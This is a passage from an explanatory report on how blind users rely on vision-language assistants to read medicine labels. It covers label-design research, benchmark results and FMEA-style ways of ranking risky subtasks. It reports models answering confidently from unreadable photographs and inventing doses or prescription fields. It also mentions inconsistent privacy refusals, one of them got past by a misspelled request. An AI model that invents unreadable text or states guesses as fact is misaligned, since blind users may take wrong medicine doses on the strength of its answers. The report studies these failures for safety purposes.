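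The main field study is much less encouraging. Zhong and colleagues (2016) examined pharmacy records from 42 US children's hospitals between 2004 and 2012, covering more than 1.6 million stays. They looked for orders of one drug that staff soon replaced with its look-alike, which suggests someone had caught a mistake (Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, *Tall Man Lettering Falls Short as Error Prevention Strategy*). These switches occurred in about 0.9 of every 1,000 stays, and the rate did not fall after the 2007 recommendation.

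This is weaker evidence against tall man lettering than it appears. Larmené-Beld and colleagues point out that nobody knows which of the hospitals adopted it, when, or for which drugs. The study's method also misses every error that went unnoticed, and it may count some deliberate changes of treatment as errors. Still, if the hospitals were using tall man lettering at all, a large and reliable benefit should have produced some detectable change across 1.6 million stays.

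### Why laboratory gains may not carry over

Participants in these experiments made errors in 3% to 24% of trials, while the hospitals recorded fewer than one suspicious switch per 1,000 stays. The two rates have different denominators, but the gap is so wide that they probably reflect different kinds of error. Experimenters make the task hard enough that people often misperceive names. On a ward, staff may also remember the wrong name, mishear it or click on the wrong line of a menu, and capitals can do little about the first two. The medication safety researcher Bryony Dean Franklin suggests that electronic prescribing may have replaced the old look-alike errors with new ones (*Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?*, The Pharmaceutical Journal).

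In one experiment in the 2018 review, tall man letters shortened response times only when participants knew what the capitals were for. Volunteers can keep their purpose in mind during an experiment, but a nurse near the end of a shift may not, and a patient at home has probably never heard of the convention.

ISMP accepts that the clinical evidence for tall man lettering, which uses capitals to distinguish similar drug names, has gaps, but maintains that it is worth using as one safeguard among many. Its *Look Alike Tallman Letters* argues that waiting for "irrefutable, scientific proof" undervalues the existing evidence. This seems reasonable for a hospital that can change its labels cheaply. It is less relevant to a developer, who doesn't print the label and whose users mostly hear the name read aloud, without its capitals.

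Laboratory tests seem to be good at identifying which drug names people confuse. Larmené-Beld and colleagues describe a study by Schroeder and others in which error rates on tests of memory and perception predicted the rates of real mix-ups in community pharmacies. Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates*. A developer can therefore put some trust in a list of confusable pairs, although the remedy hospitals use with such lists remains unproven.

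Packs can also be easy to confuse. Pons and colleagues note that makers of generic drugs tend to use one layout for their whole range. Evidence that colour helps people tell medicines apart is mixed. *Investigation of Redundant Visual Patterns to Improve Usability of Labels* cites a study in a simulated intensive care unit, in which colour-coded labels helped staff identify bags of fluid, and a 36-month study of an anaesthesia department, in which coloured labels did not reduce syringe swaps. Other researchers found that shape and size predicted swaps better than colour did.

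Blind people can also use shape and size to tell some medicines apart by touch, so they have little reason to photograph those. The packs they do photograph for an assistant are therefore likely to include a disproportionate share of near-identical boxes.

### Repeating an instruction and following it

Terry Davis and colleagues (2006) tested whether people knew what to do after reading a label, rather than only whether they could read the words. They recruited 395 English-speaking patients from the waiting rooms of three clinics in medically underserved communities, excluding anyone with severe visual impairment. Each patient looked at five labelled bottles and explained how they would take each medicine. Three doctors who knew nothing about the patients marked the answers, and a panel of five settled the 147 answers they disagreed on.

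*Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions* (Lin, 2007) reports that 374 of patients' 1,975 answers about medication instructions (19%) were wrong. About half of the wrong answers concerned the dose, 28% concerned the frequency, and only 5.8% came from failing to find the instructions. MDedge's *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading* reports that 47% of patients misunderstood at least one label. A common mistake was to give a child a tablespoon of amoxicillin instead of a teaspoon, which triples the dose.

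Patients had more trouble with complicated instructions. Of the patients, 91% understood "Take one tablet by mouth once each day". They did worst with a label that combined three quantities: one tablet, twice daily, for seven days.

The researchers then showed patients a bottle of guaifenesin, a cough medicine, with the instruction to take two tablets by mouth twice daily, and 84% stated the instruction correctly. The researchers asked those patients to count out a day's supply, which is four tablets. Among patients with adequate literacy, 80% produced the right number. The share fell to 63% among those who read at the level of a 13- or 14-year-old, and to 35% among those who read at the level of a 12-year-old or below.

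The test measured arithmetic as well as reading, as Davis and colleagues acknowledged, and they did not observe anyone taking medicine at home. The patients had not been prescribed these medicines and had no pharmacist to explain the labels. But the study shows that people can read a label correctly without understanding it, and the gap between reading and understanding was wide among patients with low literacy.

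An assistant can transcribe a label perfectly and the user can still take the wrong dose. A developer who tests only whether the answer matches the label will count that as a success. The assistant could add that two tablets twice daily makes four a day, and this kind of explanation may help some users more than a better camera would. But explanations can also introduce errors. "Two in the morning and two in the evening" is easier to follow than "two tablets twice daily", but the times are the assistant's interpretation and may not be what the doctor intended. A sensible compromise is to read out the label's exact words first and keep any explanation separate.

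### Better labels and what they achieve

Jeetu and Girish list the design rules that grew out of this research. A patient-centred label puts the drug's name and instructions ahead of the pharmacy's logo and uses larger type without serifs. Bold and highlighting are only for information that patients need, and all text runs horizontally. The label gives explicit times instead of "twice daily", following a universal medication schedule that assigns doses to fixed parts of the day. The US Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines, has adopted much of this in chapter 17 of its compendium, on prescription container labels. For print size, the Canadian Association of Optometrists cites ISMP's minimum of 12 point for the patient's name, the drug's name and the dose. (Braille and talking labels are a different approach, since they avoid print altogether.)

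The list recommends numerals over words, and "2" is quicker to find than "two", but numerals are easier to misread when the print is damaged. A small mark can turn a 1 into a 7, while a reader can usually work out a smudged "one" from the letters that remain legible.

There is good evidence that larger type, lists, headings, white space and simple language make medicine labels easier to read. *Effect of Content and Format of Prescription Drug Labels on Readability* (2007), a systematic review that included 69 studies of labels, supports these features but found little evidence connecting label design to safety, health or whether people took their medicines as prescribed.

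Later evidence is not much stronger. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* describes a pilot trial in which 76 hospital patients received either standard or patient-centred labels for five medicines, answered questions about them and sorted the tablets into a 24-hour pill box. The two groups did not differ significantly overall, though a pilot of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. People with limited health literacy gained no extra benefit from the patient-centred labels. Patients who said they found instructions hard to understand scored higher with those labels (10.00 against 8.43), but they were only one subgroup in a small trial.

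Better standards also help only if pharmacies follow them. None of the 24 labels that Latham and colleagues collected fully met the British guidelines, so assistants will be reading poor labels for years.

### Warning signs in a photograph

Some of these features are visible in the photograph, but others become clear only after the assistant has read part of the label. The table lists those a developer could plausibly test for.

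| Warning sign | Effect on human readers | What the developer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Small type | Far fewer people could read enough of the label under simulated moderate impairment | Height of the letters in the image |
| Weak contrast, including embossed dates and print on foil or glass | Slower and less accurate reading of ampoules | Difference in brightness between letters and background |
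| Curved surface | Slower reading but no more mistakes | Lines that run out of view |
| Glare | Difficulty for many older readers | Bright patches that cover text |
| A name with a known look-alike | Mix-ups in pharmacies as well as in laboratories | Match against a published list of confusable names |
| Several quantities in one instruction | More misunderstanding, even when people can read the words | Number of doses, times and durations in the text |
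| No frequency on the label | The reader has to guess or ask | Whether the answer contains a frequency that the image does not |

Small type, similar names and complicated instructions have the best evidence of causing mistakes, and not just slow reading. The evidence for treating curved labels and glare as warning signs comes mainly from how machines perform. The last check is also the hardest, because a model that invents a dosing frequency may report, when asked, that the label shows it.

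None of these signs measures how much harm a mistake would do. A methotrexate bottle with "once a week" in crisp 12-point type on a flat white label would show almost none of them, while a worn tube of hand cream could show several. If a developer used legibility alone to decide when the assistant should be careful, the assistant would take more care with the hand cream than with the methotrexate.

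## How vision-language models misread labels, and how often

An assistant can misread a methotrexate bottle even when the label is printed in crisp 12-point type, because errors can occur at any step from capturing the image to speaking the answer. The user may blur the image or cut off part of the label. The model may then confuse two characters, or make up a likely phrase where the image is too unclear to read.

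### What the camera loses

Garg, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI tools to identify products. Two thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part, and 63% of respondents usually needed two or three attempts. Only six felt very or extremely confident that they would know why a photograph wasn't good enough. Garg and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of medicine packaging photographs taken by blind people, which found that only 46% of the 265 photographs were legible.

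They then measured how much bad photographs affect accuracy, using VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took to get help with visual questions. The researchers left out any product they could not identify themselves, so a sighted person could recognise everything in the set. Four models had to name each product, its brand and its variety, and a serious error in any of these made the answer wrong.

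| Defects in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.4% | 95.9% | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| Any | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 44.1% | 36.4% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.7% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 84.0% | 76.0% | 56.4% | 50.8% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 36.4% |
| Several | 670 | 69.3% | 66.4% | 35.7% | 27.9% |

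GPT-4.1's error rate was about fifteen times as high on the defective photographs (25.1%) as on the clean ones (1.6%). To separate the defects, Garg and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a right answer. For GPT-4.1 and a product without a large panel of text, its main terms are

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 3.60 − 2.11 × blur − 1.81 × framing − 1.61 × rotation

where p is the probability of a right answer and each defect counts as 1 if present and 0 if not. (The full equation has further terms for combinations of defects.) A clean photograph gives odds of about 37 to 1, or 97%. Blur alone cuts the odds to about 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

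Some of the wrong answers were detailed. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup, gave a brand, and described a picture of strawberries on the label. When bad framing left only "Tid" and "DS" visible on another product, GPT-4.1 and Gemini correctly named Tide Pods. It is useful for a model to complete a famous brand name from a fragment, but a dose with a missing digit could be any of several numbers, and the model may pick the wrong one.

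Curved labels seem to be less of a problem than they were. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite a 13% score for curved surfaces, but it comes from Granquist and colleagues' test of older reading tools, which did not use vision-language models. In clean photographs, GPT-4.1 recognised 98.5% of products with rounded labels and 98.3% of those with neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text. However, a product's name is usually in large print on the front, while its instructions are in small print that runs round the side. One survey respondent complained that AI tools did not read all the instructions on rounded containers such as eye drop bottles. Curvature may now cause trouble mainly by hiding part of a line.

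These four models are old by late-2026 standards, and their successors would probably do better on the same photographs, though no model can read words that a photograph doesn't show.

### Why the gap fills with a plausible dose

If glare smears the word after "take 4 tablets once a", older text recognition, which works mainly from shapes, might output "once a vv k" or drop the word, and a listener would notice. Such software had other faults. *Scene Text Access* reports that when seven blind volunteers tested Seeing AI's Short Text mode, it often interrupted a sentence to start reading again.

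A vision-language model combines the shapes with its expectations about what such text usually says. An idealised version of this is Bayes' rule, written here as odds:

P(week | image) / P(day | image) = [P(image | week) / P(image | day)] × [P(week) / P(day)]

The first factor on the right is how much better the smear fits "week" than "day". The second is how common "week" is relative to "day" in that position, before considering the image. If "day" is 20 times as common and the smear fits both words equally well, the model will answer "day" with a probability of about 95%. For "week" to become the likelier answer, the smear would have to fit it more than 20 times as well as "day". The 20 is invented and models don't perform this calculation explicitly, but the example shows why a wrong word is likely to be a common one.

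The rest of the label affects these expectations too. A model trained on enough medical text may favour "week" after the word "methotrexate" and get this bottle right. The risk is then that it misreads unusual labels, where a doctor has deliberately chosen an uncommon dose or the pharmacy has made a mistake. If a pharmacy mistakenly printed "daily" on a methotrexate label and the assistant read out "weekly", the user would hear a safe instruction but not learn of the error.

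Some models correct misspelled words even when the text is perfectly clear. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on 1,455 pages of text, so that "standard" might become "sdanartd", and had 15 systems transcribe the pages. When GPT-5.4-mini got a scrambled English word wrong, it had restored the original word 24% of the time, compared with 59% for olmOCR-2, a vision-language model specialised in reading documents. GPT-5.4-mini misread only 3.4% of the scrambled words, so it restored fewer than one in a hundred overall. Two traditional recognisers, Tesseract and docTR, never restored a word. Neither did Gemini 3 Flash, which suggests that vision-language models need not have this fault.

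Lee and colleagues studied what happens inside a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by highlighting single words and asking it to read them. In its early and late layers, the model gave scrambled words more attention, meaning more weight in its computation, than normal spellings, so it had not overlooked them. It corrected a scrambled word more often when its internal representation of that word closely matched that of the original. It corrected about 5% of words in the quarter with the closest match and none in the half with the weakest.

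Short words were the most vulnerable. The model corrected 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. "Once", "twice", "daily" and "weekly" all have four to six letters. Medicine labels rarely have scrambled spelling, but a smudge that leaves most of a short word intact could plausibly have the same effect.

The alterations also caused errors elsewhere on the page. GPT-5.4-mini misread 0.73% of words on the original pages, but 2.45% of the untouched words on pages where other words were scrambled. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate rose sevenfold. When that model gave an unrelated word in the highlighting test, it was usually another word from the same page. If the same thing happens on medicine labels, a model could report the number of tablets as the strength when the printed strength is damaged.

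A model's expectations about language help it less when it reads strings that carry little meaning. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports that models that read meaningful words accurately can fail when those words are replaced with meaningless ones. Batch numbers and the codes stamped on pills are close to meaningless, and an unfamiliar drug name may be too. A medicine's strength is also hard to guess from context, because "2.5 mg" and "25 mg" fit equally well into most sentences.

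Older software is not necessarily more accurate overall. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared five vision-language models with two traditional recognisers on old Greek and Arabic books. The most accurate system in each language was a traditional recogniser trained on similar books, but the other traditional recogniser, Tesseract, did worse than most of the vision-language models. The vision-language models were more likely to replace a word with another real word, so an overall accuracy score is a poor guide to how easily errors can be detected. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) adds that high scores on clean modern documents may partly reflect skill at predicting language, which may become a liability when the print is badly damaged.

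### What went wrong in the diary study

The diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gives an idea of how often users get false answers in everyday life. Participants asked GPT-4o 626 follow-up questions about their photographs. The researchers judged that 549 of them could be answered from the photograph, and checked each reply against it.

| Reply | All answerable questions (549) | Questions about text (156) |
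|---|---|---|
| Right or partly right, with nothing false | 346 (63%) | 64 (41%) |
| Partly or wholly false | 122 (22%) | 54 (35%) |
| Abstention | 59 (11%) | 28 (18%) |
| Question ignored, or no reply | 22 (4%) | 10 (6%) |

A model that declines to answer may be unhelpful, but it does not give the user a wrong dose. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know how often the answers the model does give are false. For questions about text, 54 of 118 such answers were false (45.8%), compared with 26.1% for all questions.

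GPT-4o's 46% figure covers questions about recipes, menus, letters and screens as well as medicines, so it is not an error rate for medicine labels. A long answer with one false detail also counted as partly false. The figure excludes 77 questions that the researchers judged unanswerable, for example because the photograph was too blurred. GPT-4o tended to answer confidently when text was unreadable, so including those questions might have made the result worse. GPT-4o is also two years old, and current assistants may have a different error rate.

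The kinds of error will probably change less than the error rate. Many errors were subtle, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time or a 100 mg medicine dose confused with 200 mg. Both doses are common strengths, so neither would sound odd, and a user could easily take twice or half the intended dose.

Participants trusted the app's information despite this error rate. They rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and gave one of the two lowest ratings to only 26 of 446 entries. Low ratings usually came when someone discovered the error immediately. For example, the app told one participant that a cheese had no blue mould on it, but a friend could see the mould. Trust may also have been high because 92% of the app's opening descriptions contained no false details. People who have heard several accurate descriptions of a room have little reason to suspect that the app is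 much worse at reading numbers.

In *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, an early analysis of 60 diary entries, Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that participants trusted the app they used to identify medicines and give advice on doses. They also cite an experiment in which blind and low-vision people tended to find long answers plausible whether or not they were correct.

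### Abstaining for the wrong reason

In the diary study, GPT-4o guessed when it could not read text, whereas an ideal assistant would abstain. When it did abstain from questions about text, it was mostly because the content seemed sensitive. It refused to read the details of one participant's letter but transcribed another's in full, including salary payments. It also read out medical labels with participants' full names on them. One participant accidentally got round a refusal to describe someone by misspelling the request.

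As a result, users could not judge whether the print was legible by whether the model answered or refused. The model might refuse to read a sharp photograph of a prescription because it shows the user's name, then answer confidently from a blurred photograph that cuts the name off.

Other models have had similar trouble. Hildebrandt (2026) reports in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* that researchers tested 13 publicly available models, in some cases with images that did not contain enough information for a reliable answer. Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, said that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers".

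Training can make models less likely to invent text they cannot read. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test from documents such as identity cards, receipts and prescriptions, with some characters blurred or covered. A model had to report the characters that a person could still make out and leave a space for the rest. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, by rewarding it for doing this. It then scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on accuracy without invented text, and its performance on standard tasks did not drop significantly.

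An assistant with this skill could tell the user that the damaged methotrexate label says "take 4 tablets once a" and that the next word is unreadable. The user would then have all the legible text and know what to ask the pharmacist. This is more useful than refusing to read the whole label, and much safer than guessing the missing word.

### Handwritten prescriptions in 2026

Newer models still invent information and skip legible text, at least on difficult documents. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, September 2026) tested four models on 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. Each model had to copy each prescription from an image into a blank form three times, starting afresh each time.

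The main score, F, balances two quantities. Precision (P) is the share of the fields the model filled in that it got right, and recall (R) is the share of the fields with something on the prescription that it got right:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that fills in 90 of 100 fields and gets 60 right has a precision of 67% (60 of 90), a recall of 60% (60 of 100) and an F score of 63%. Inventing entries lowers precision and skipping them lowers recall, so neither can raise the F score. Because the F score combines both kinds of error, Somil and colleagues also reported each kind separately.

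| Model | F, medicine table | F, rest of the prescription | Hard-to-read fields attempted | Absent fields left blank | Invented drugs or ingredients per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 57.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 92.6% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.1% | 78.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 0.88 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 49.5% | 78.9% | 75.8% | 91.3% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.1% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 79.4% | 0.92 |

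The medicine scores do not mean that the models misread about half of all doses. The medicine table is scored pass or fail, so a drug name with one wrong letter gets no credit, while a near miss elsewhere on the prescription gets partial credit. The table also includes each drug's active ingredient, which doctors rarely write down, so the model has to infer it from the brand name. Wrong inferences account for most of the "invented" items in the last column, and they are errors of pharmacological knowledge rather than reading. Handwriting is also much harder to read than a printed label.

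The columns on attempts and blanks are more informative for a developer. People had managed to read every field in the "hard-to-read" group, but the models skipped 19% to 24% of them. The models also skipped 11% to 14% of the clearly legible fields, and they filled in 7% to 21% of the fields that were absent from the prescription. Making a model more cautious overall may not correct this, because the model could skip more legible doses and still invent others. The two models that attempted the most hard-to-read fields, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, also filled in absent fields most often.

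These were frontier models in mid-2026, but all four companies have since released newer ones, so the absolute scores may already be out of date. The case for measuring invention and abstention separately does not depend on those scores.

### Pills and printed labels

Someone who has lost the packaging may photograph the pill itself. In *Identification of kidney-related medications using AI from self-captured pill images* (2024), Sheikh, Dreesman and colleagues gave versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o sharp, well-lit photographs of 25 drugs, showing both sides of each pill. The models identified 22 (88%) correctly in every round of testing between December 2023 and August 2024.

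The models also misidentified the same three pills every time because they misread the code stamped on each one. One was a 50 mg tablet of hydrochlorothiazide, a drug for high blood pressure, which the models identified as 25 mg after reading "2089" as "2003". A person who needed 50 mg might then take two tablets and get 100 mg. Asking again would not have exposed the error, since every version repeated it.

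Another of the three was a 90 mg tablet of nifedipine, also for high blood pressure. In 2023 GPT-4 identified it as metformin, a diabetes drug. By August 2024 both versions named nifedipine correctly but gave the strength as 5 mg. The later answer was more accurate, but a patient who takes nifedipine would be less likely to question it.

Thetbanthad, Sathanarugsawait and Praneetpolgrang (2025), in *Application of Generative Artificial Intelligence Models for Accurate Prescription Label Identification*, tested a two-step system on 100 printed Thai prescription labels. Conventional text recognition extracted the words, and then a language model interpreted them using a drug database. The system was 94% accurate. This is encouraging, but a general assistant that answers directly from a photograph, without a database, could do better or worse.

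Thetbanthad and colleagues also summarise earlier recognisers, some with higher scores. One system sorted photographs into 108 types of drug packaging with 99.4% accuracy. Because such a system chooses from a fixed list, it cannot output the name of a nonexistent drug, but it cannot read instructions a pharmacist has added for one patient either. Another system, from 2022, flattened the image of a label on a cylindrical bottle and located the key points on the label with 98% accuracy. Flattening corrects the distortion but cannot recover text from the back of the bottle.

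In *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety*, Sachin and Karthikeyan (2026) reviewed 91 studies of medicine recognition and found that few tested their systems on outside data, on medicines absent from the training set, or in clinical use. High scores often come from controlled photographs of a limited range of products, so they are weak evidence of how well a system would perform on a dim photograph of an unfamiliar box.

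The pill and printed-label results all come from systems built in 2024 or earlier. They are useful for deciding which mistakes to test for, but not for estimating how often a late-2026 assistant will misread a pharmacy label. To estimate that, a developer would need to test the current model on photographs taken by blind users and score the drug, strength, dosing frequency and warnings separately.

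### Fewer errors, more reliance

Models have improved and will probably continue to, so a developer might expect injuries to fall in proportion. They may not, because people tend to check a source less often when it is usually right. A simple model of the expected number of injuries is

H = N × e × r × h

where N is the number of answers about medicines, e is the share that are wrong, r is the share of wrong answers that users act on without an independent check, and h is the chance that such an error causes an injury before anyone notices it. Suppose a better model cuts e from 10% to 4%, but users become more trusting and r rises from 30% to 80%. The share of answers that are both wrong and acted on goes from 3.0% to 3.2%, so the better model does slightly more harm.

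Those numbers are invented, and the evidence that reliance rises in this way is indirect. Gonzalez Penuela's team ran a similar diary study with an older app that did not use a vision-language model. Its descriptions averaged 1.96 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 2.9 for GPT-4o. Average trust also rose, from 2.43 to 3.07 on a four-point scale (converted from five points). One participant in the newer study gradually stopped cross-checking answers after the app had been right many times.

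In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 39 of 86 respondents (45%) said that they always or mostly used AI alone to read medicine labels. More than half rarely or never asked a sighted person to check what AI told them about products. These studies measured trust and habits, and neither followed the same people as their assistant improved.

Greater reliance can offset better accuracy only up to a point, because r cannot exceed 100%. If users already act on half of all wrong answers without checking, complete trust would double that share. Cutting the error rate by more than half would then still reduce the number of wrong answers users act on, provided they asked no more questions. N has no such limit, though, and people who find an assistant reliable will probably ask it about more medicines. The value of h could also increase if the remaining errors are harder to notice, as when GPT-4o gave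 the right name for the nifedipine tablet but the wrong strength.

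## Working out which subtasks can injure someone

Any pharmacist would recognize the methotrexate bottle as dangerous, but it is harder to decide which of a general assistant's other subtasks could also injure someone. Engineers and medical device regulators have methods for this that begin with a list of what people do with the product.

### Start from what people ask

A developer who lists the dangerous subtasks from memory will probably miss some. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, tested how well experienced staff foresee failures. In 2009 two teams at English teaching hospitals mapped how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, and listed what could go wrong. The researchers then compared the lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the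 other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and hospital staff don't report everything. Still, the gap is striking. An assistant's developers could easily make the same omission if they list wrong answers but forget cases where the assistant gives no answer and someone misses a dose.

The assistant's records are a better starting point. With users' permission, a developer can sort a sample of real photographs and questions into subtasks, keeping even the rare ones. The diary study described earlier turned up a crossing light and a mouldy cheese, which few people would think to list. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends complaint files, staff who train customers, journal articles and ISMP's newsletters as sources of known problems.

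The developer next breaks each subtask into smaller actions. The FDA guidance does this for a blood glucose meter, where the user inserts a test strip, lances a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the value, interprets it and decides what to do. For the methotrexate bottle, the user finds the bottle, photographs the side with the instructions, asks a question, hears the answer, works out what it means, and counts out and takes the tablets. For each action, the developer lists what the user or the assistant could get wrong. The assistant could do so by giving a wrong name, strength, frequency or date, omitting a warning, inventing text, or abstaining.

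The analysis should cover both use errors and the assistant's own failures, because FDA's 2016 definition of a "use error" excludes anything caused solely by device failure. Someone who hears "once a day" and takes the tablets once a day has used the assistant as intended, so an analysis confined to use errors could miss the methotrexate misreading.

Twenty subtasks with seven possible misreadings each would make 140 entries, so the developer needs a way to rank them.

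### Failure mode and effects analysis

The usual engineering method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways each step can go wrong, called failure modes, then works out the causes and effects of each and decides which to fix. PSQH's *Healthcare FMEA in the Veterans Health Administration* traces the method from a 1949 US military manual through NASA's Apollo programme to the car industry. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists it among techniques that could apply to advanced AI.

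In the standard version, the team rates each failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

S is severity, O is how often the failure occurs, and D is how hard it is to detect. The table applies these ratings to three misreadings, using invented values.

| Misreading | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can: wrong flavour | 1 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
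| Salad: use-by date read as a week later | 4 | 7 | 7 | 196 |
| Methotrexate: once a week read as once a day | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

A developer who worked down the list by score would fix the salad before the methotrexate.

The problem is that the ratings are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily two and a half times as bad. If the team had labelled the top category 20 instead of 10, the categories would be in the same order, but the methotrexate would score 320 and come first. The ranking therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers and doesn't measure risk. Shebl and colleagues concluded that multiplying the ratings is mathematically invalid for this reason.

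They also give an example of how unevenly the scores respond to changes. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8, with severity listed first, multiply to 192, as do ratings of 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first product but only 24 to the second. The formula therefore gives less weight to a rise in severity from 8 to 9, close to the fatal end of the scale, than to a rise from 3 to 4.

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, found a similar clash in the car industry's criteria, under which a hazardous fault that occurs without warning and a flaw in a car's fit and finish can both score 360. Quality Digest (2020) describes two manufacturing faults that both score 240, although one could kill the customer and the other is a minor annoyance.

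As a partial remedy, the car industry required attention to any fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total. According to Quality Digest, the industry's newer handbook goes further and uses a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Wheeler's simpler proposal is to rate each from 1 to 5 and write the ratings in that order as a three-digit code. The methotrexate might be 514 and the salad 244, so the methotrexate comes first. The drawback is that 511 also outranks 455, so a fatal error that almost never happens and that anyone would notice comes ahead of a frequent, well-hidden one that causes lasting injury.

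Health researchers still multiply the ratings. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* does so on the usual ten-point scales. The cut-off for a high-risk score is also largely a local choice. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of studies in children's hospital care, reports cut-offs from 65 to 212.5, although the study with the lowest cut-off rated severity out of 5.

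### Would anything catch the error later?

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital network, introduced its own version of the method in 2001. In *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues (2002) explain that when staff applied the industrial severity scale to patient care, they kept choosing the top rating, 10, because it covered both death and injury, and most failures in health care can injure someone.

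The VA National Center for Patient Safety therefore wrote new definitions for its *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)*, which has four levels each of severity and probability. Severity ranges from minor (1), meaning no injury, to catastrophic (4), which includes death and major permanent loss of function. Probability ranges from remote (1), meaning once in 5 to 30 years, to frequent (4), meaning several times a year. Multiplying the two gives a hazard score from 1 to 16.

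This repeats the mathematical mistake, since a rare death and a frequent nuisance both score 4. But the VA doesn't rely on the score alone. The team then works through four questions, which also appear in the VA's *HFMEA Decision Tree* (2003):

1. Is the hazard score 8 or higher? If so, go to question 3.
2. If the score is lower, is this step a single-point weakness, meaning that its failure is enough to cause an adverse event? If not, stop.
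3. Does an effective control already exist? If so, stop.
4. Is the hazard so obvious that someone will discover it before it interferes with the task? If so, stop. If not, the team must decide what to do about it.

Misreading the flavour on the soup can is a minor and frequent error, so it scores 4. It can't cause an adverse event by itself, so the analysis stops at question 2. If the team rates misreading the methotrexate bottle as catastrophic but remote, that also scores 4. But for a blind person who lives alone, the assistant may be the only reader of the label, so the misreading is a single-point weakness and the analysis continues.

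Question 3 sets a high standard for an effective control. The VA's example is an anaesthesia machine whose gas connectors have different threads, so staff cannot attach the wrong gas. A printed warning on the methotrexate box is far weaker, particularly for someone who cannot see it. A routine blood test might reveal the damage, but only after several doses. On question 4, the error is not obvious, because "once a day" sounds like an ordinary instruction. The methotrexate case therefore gets through all four questions, despite its low score.

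Whether a subtask can injure someone depends on the household. If a sighted partner fills the pill box from the label, an error by the assistant is not enough on its own to cause an injury. A developer cannot know who is at home, so the safest approach is to judge each subtask for the user with the fewest safeguards.

The probability scale needs adjusting too, because the VA designed it for hospitals. Even a misreading that harms each user only once in 200,000 years on average would cause harm five times a year among a million users, which the VA would call frequent. That rating alone would raise the methotrexate's score from 4 to 16.

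People are also poor at estimating these probabilities. Shebl and colleagues found little relationship between the hospital teams' probability ratings and how often staff reported the same failures. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, but staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Under-reporting may explain part of the gap, but a developer should be wary of any ranking that depends on these estimates.

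### Critical tasks

The main test in FDA's human factors guidance on medical devices is whether a task is critical, meaning that it could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. The test does not include probability. The risk table in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) has columns for severity and for whether the task is critical, but none for likelihood.

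The agency's reason is that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, and many such errors come to light only when someone watches people use the device. This is only partly true of an assistant, because a developer can measure how often the model misreads a set of labels. But the developer cannot know before release how often users will believe the answer and act on it.

FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), a draft of the current guidance, defines serious harm as death or serious injury. An injury is serious if it is life-threatening, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. Harm also includes compromised medical care, which could cover a missed dose of insulin. Under this test, finding out how often to take methotrexate and identifying an insulin pen are clearly critical tasks.

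A team that judges by severity alone can end up calling every subtask critical, because with enough imagination it can find a way for any error to cause serious harm. Misreading the label on a soup can, for example, could kill someone with a severe nut allergy. The test is then no longer useful, much like the scoring at the VA, where every failure got a 10. Device makers raised a related objection. McCarty (2023) reports that a trade association and others attacked the 2022 draft because the critical-task concept would greatly increase the need for human factors studies.

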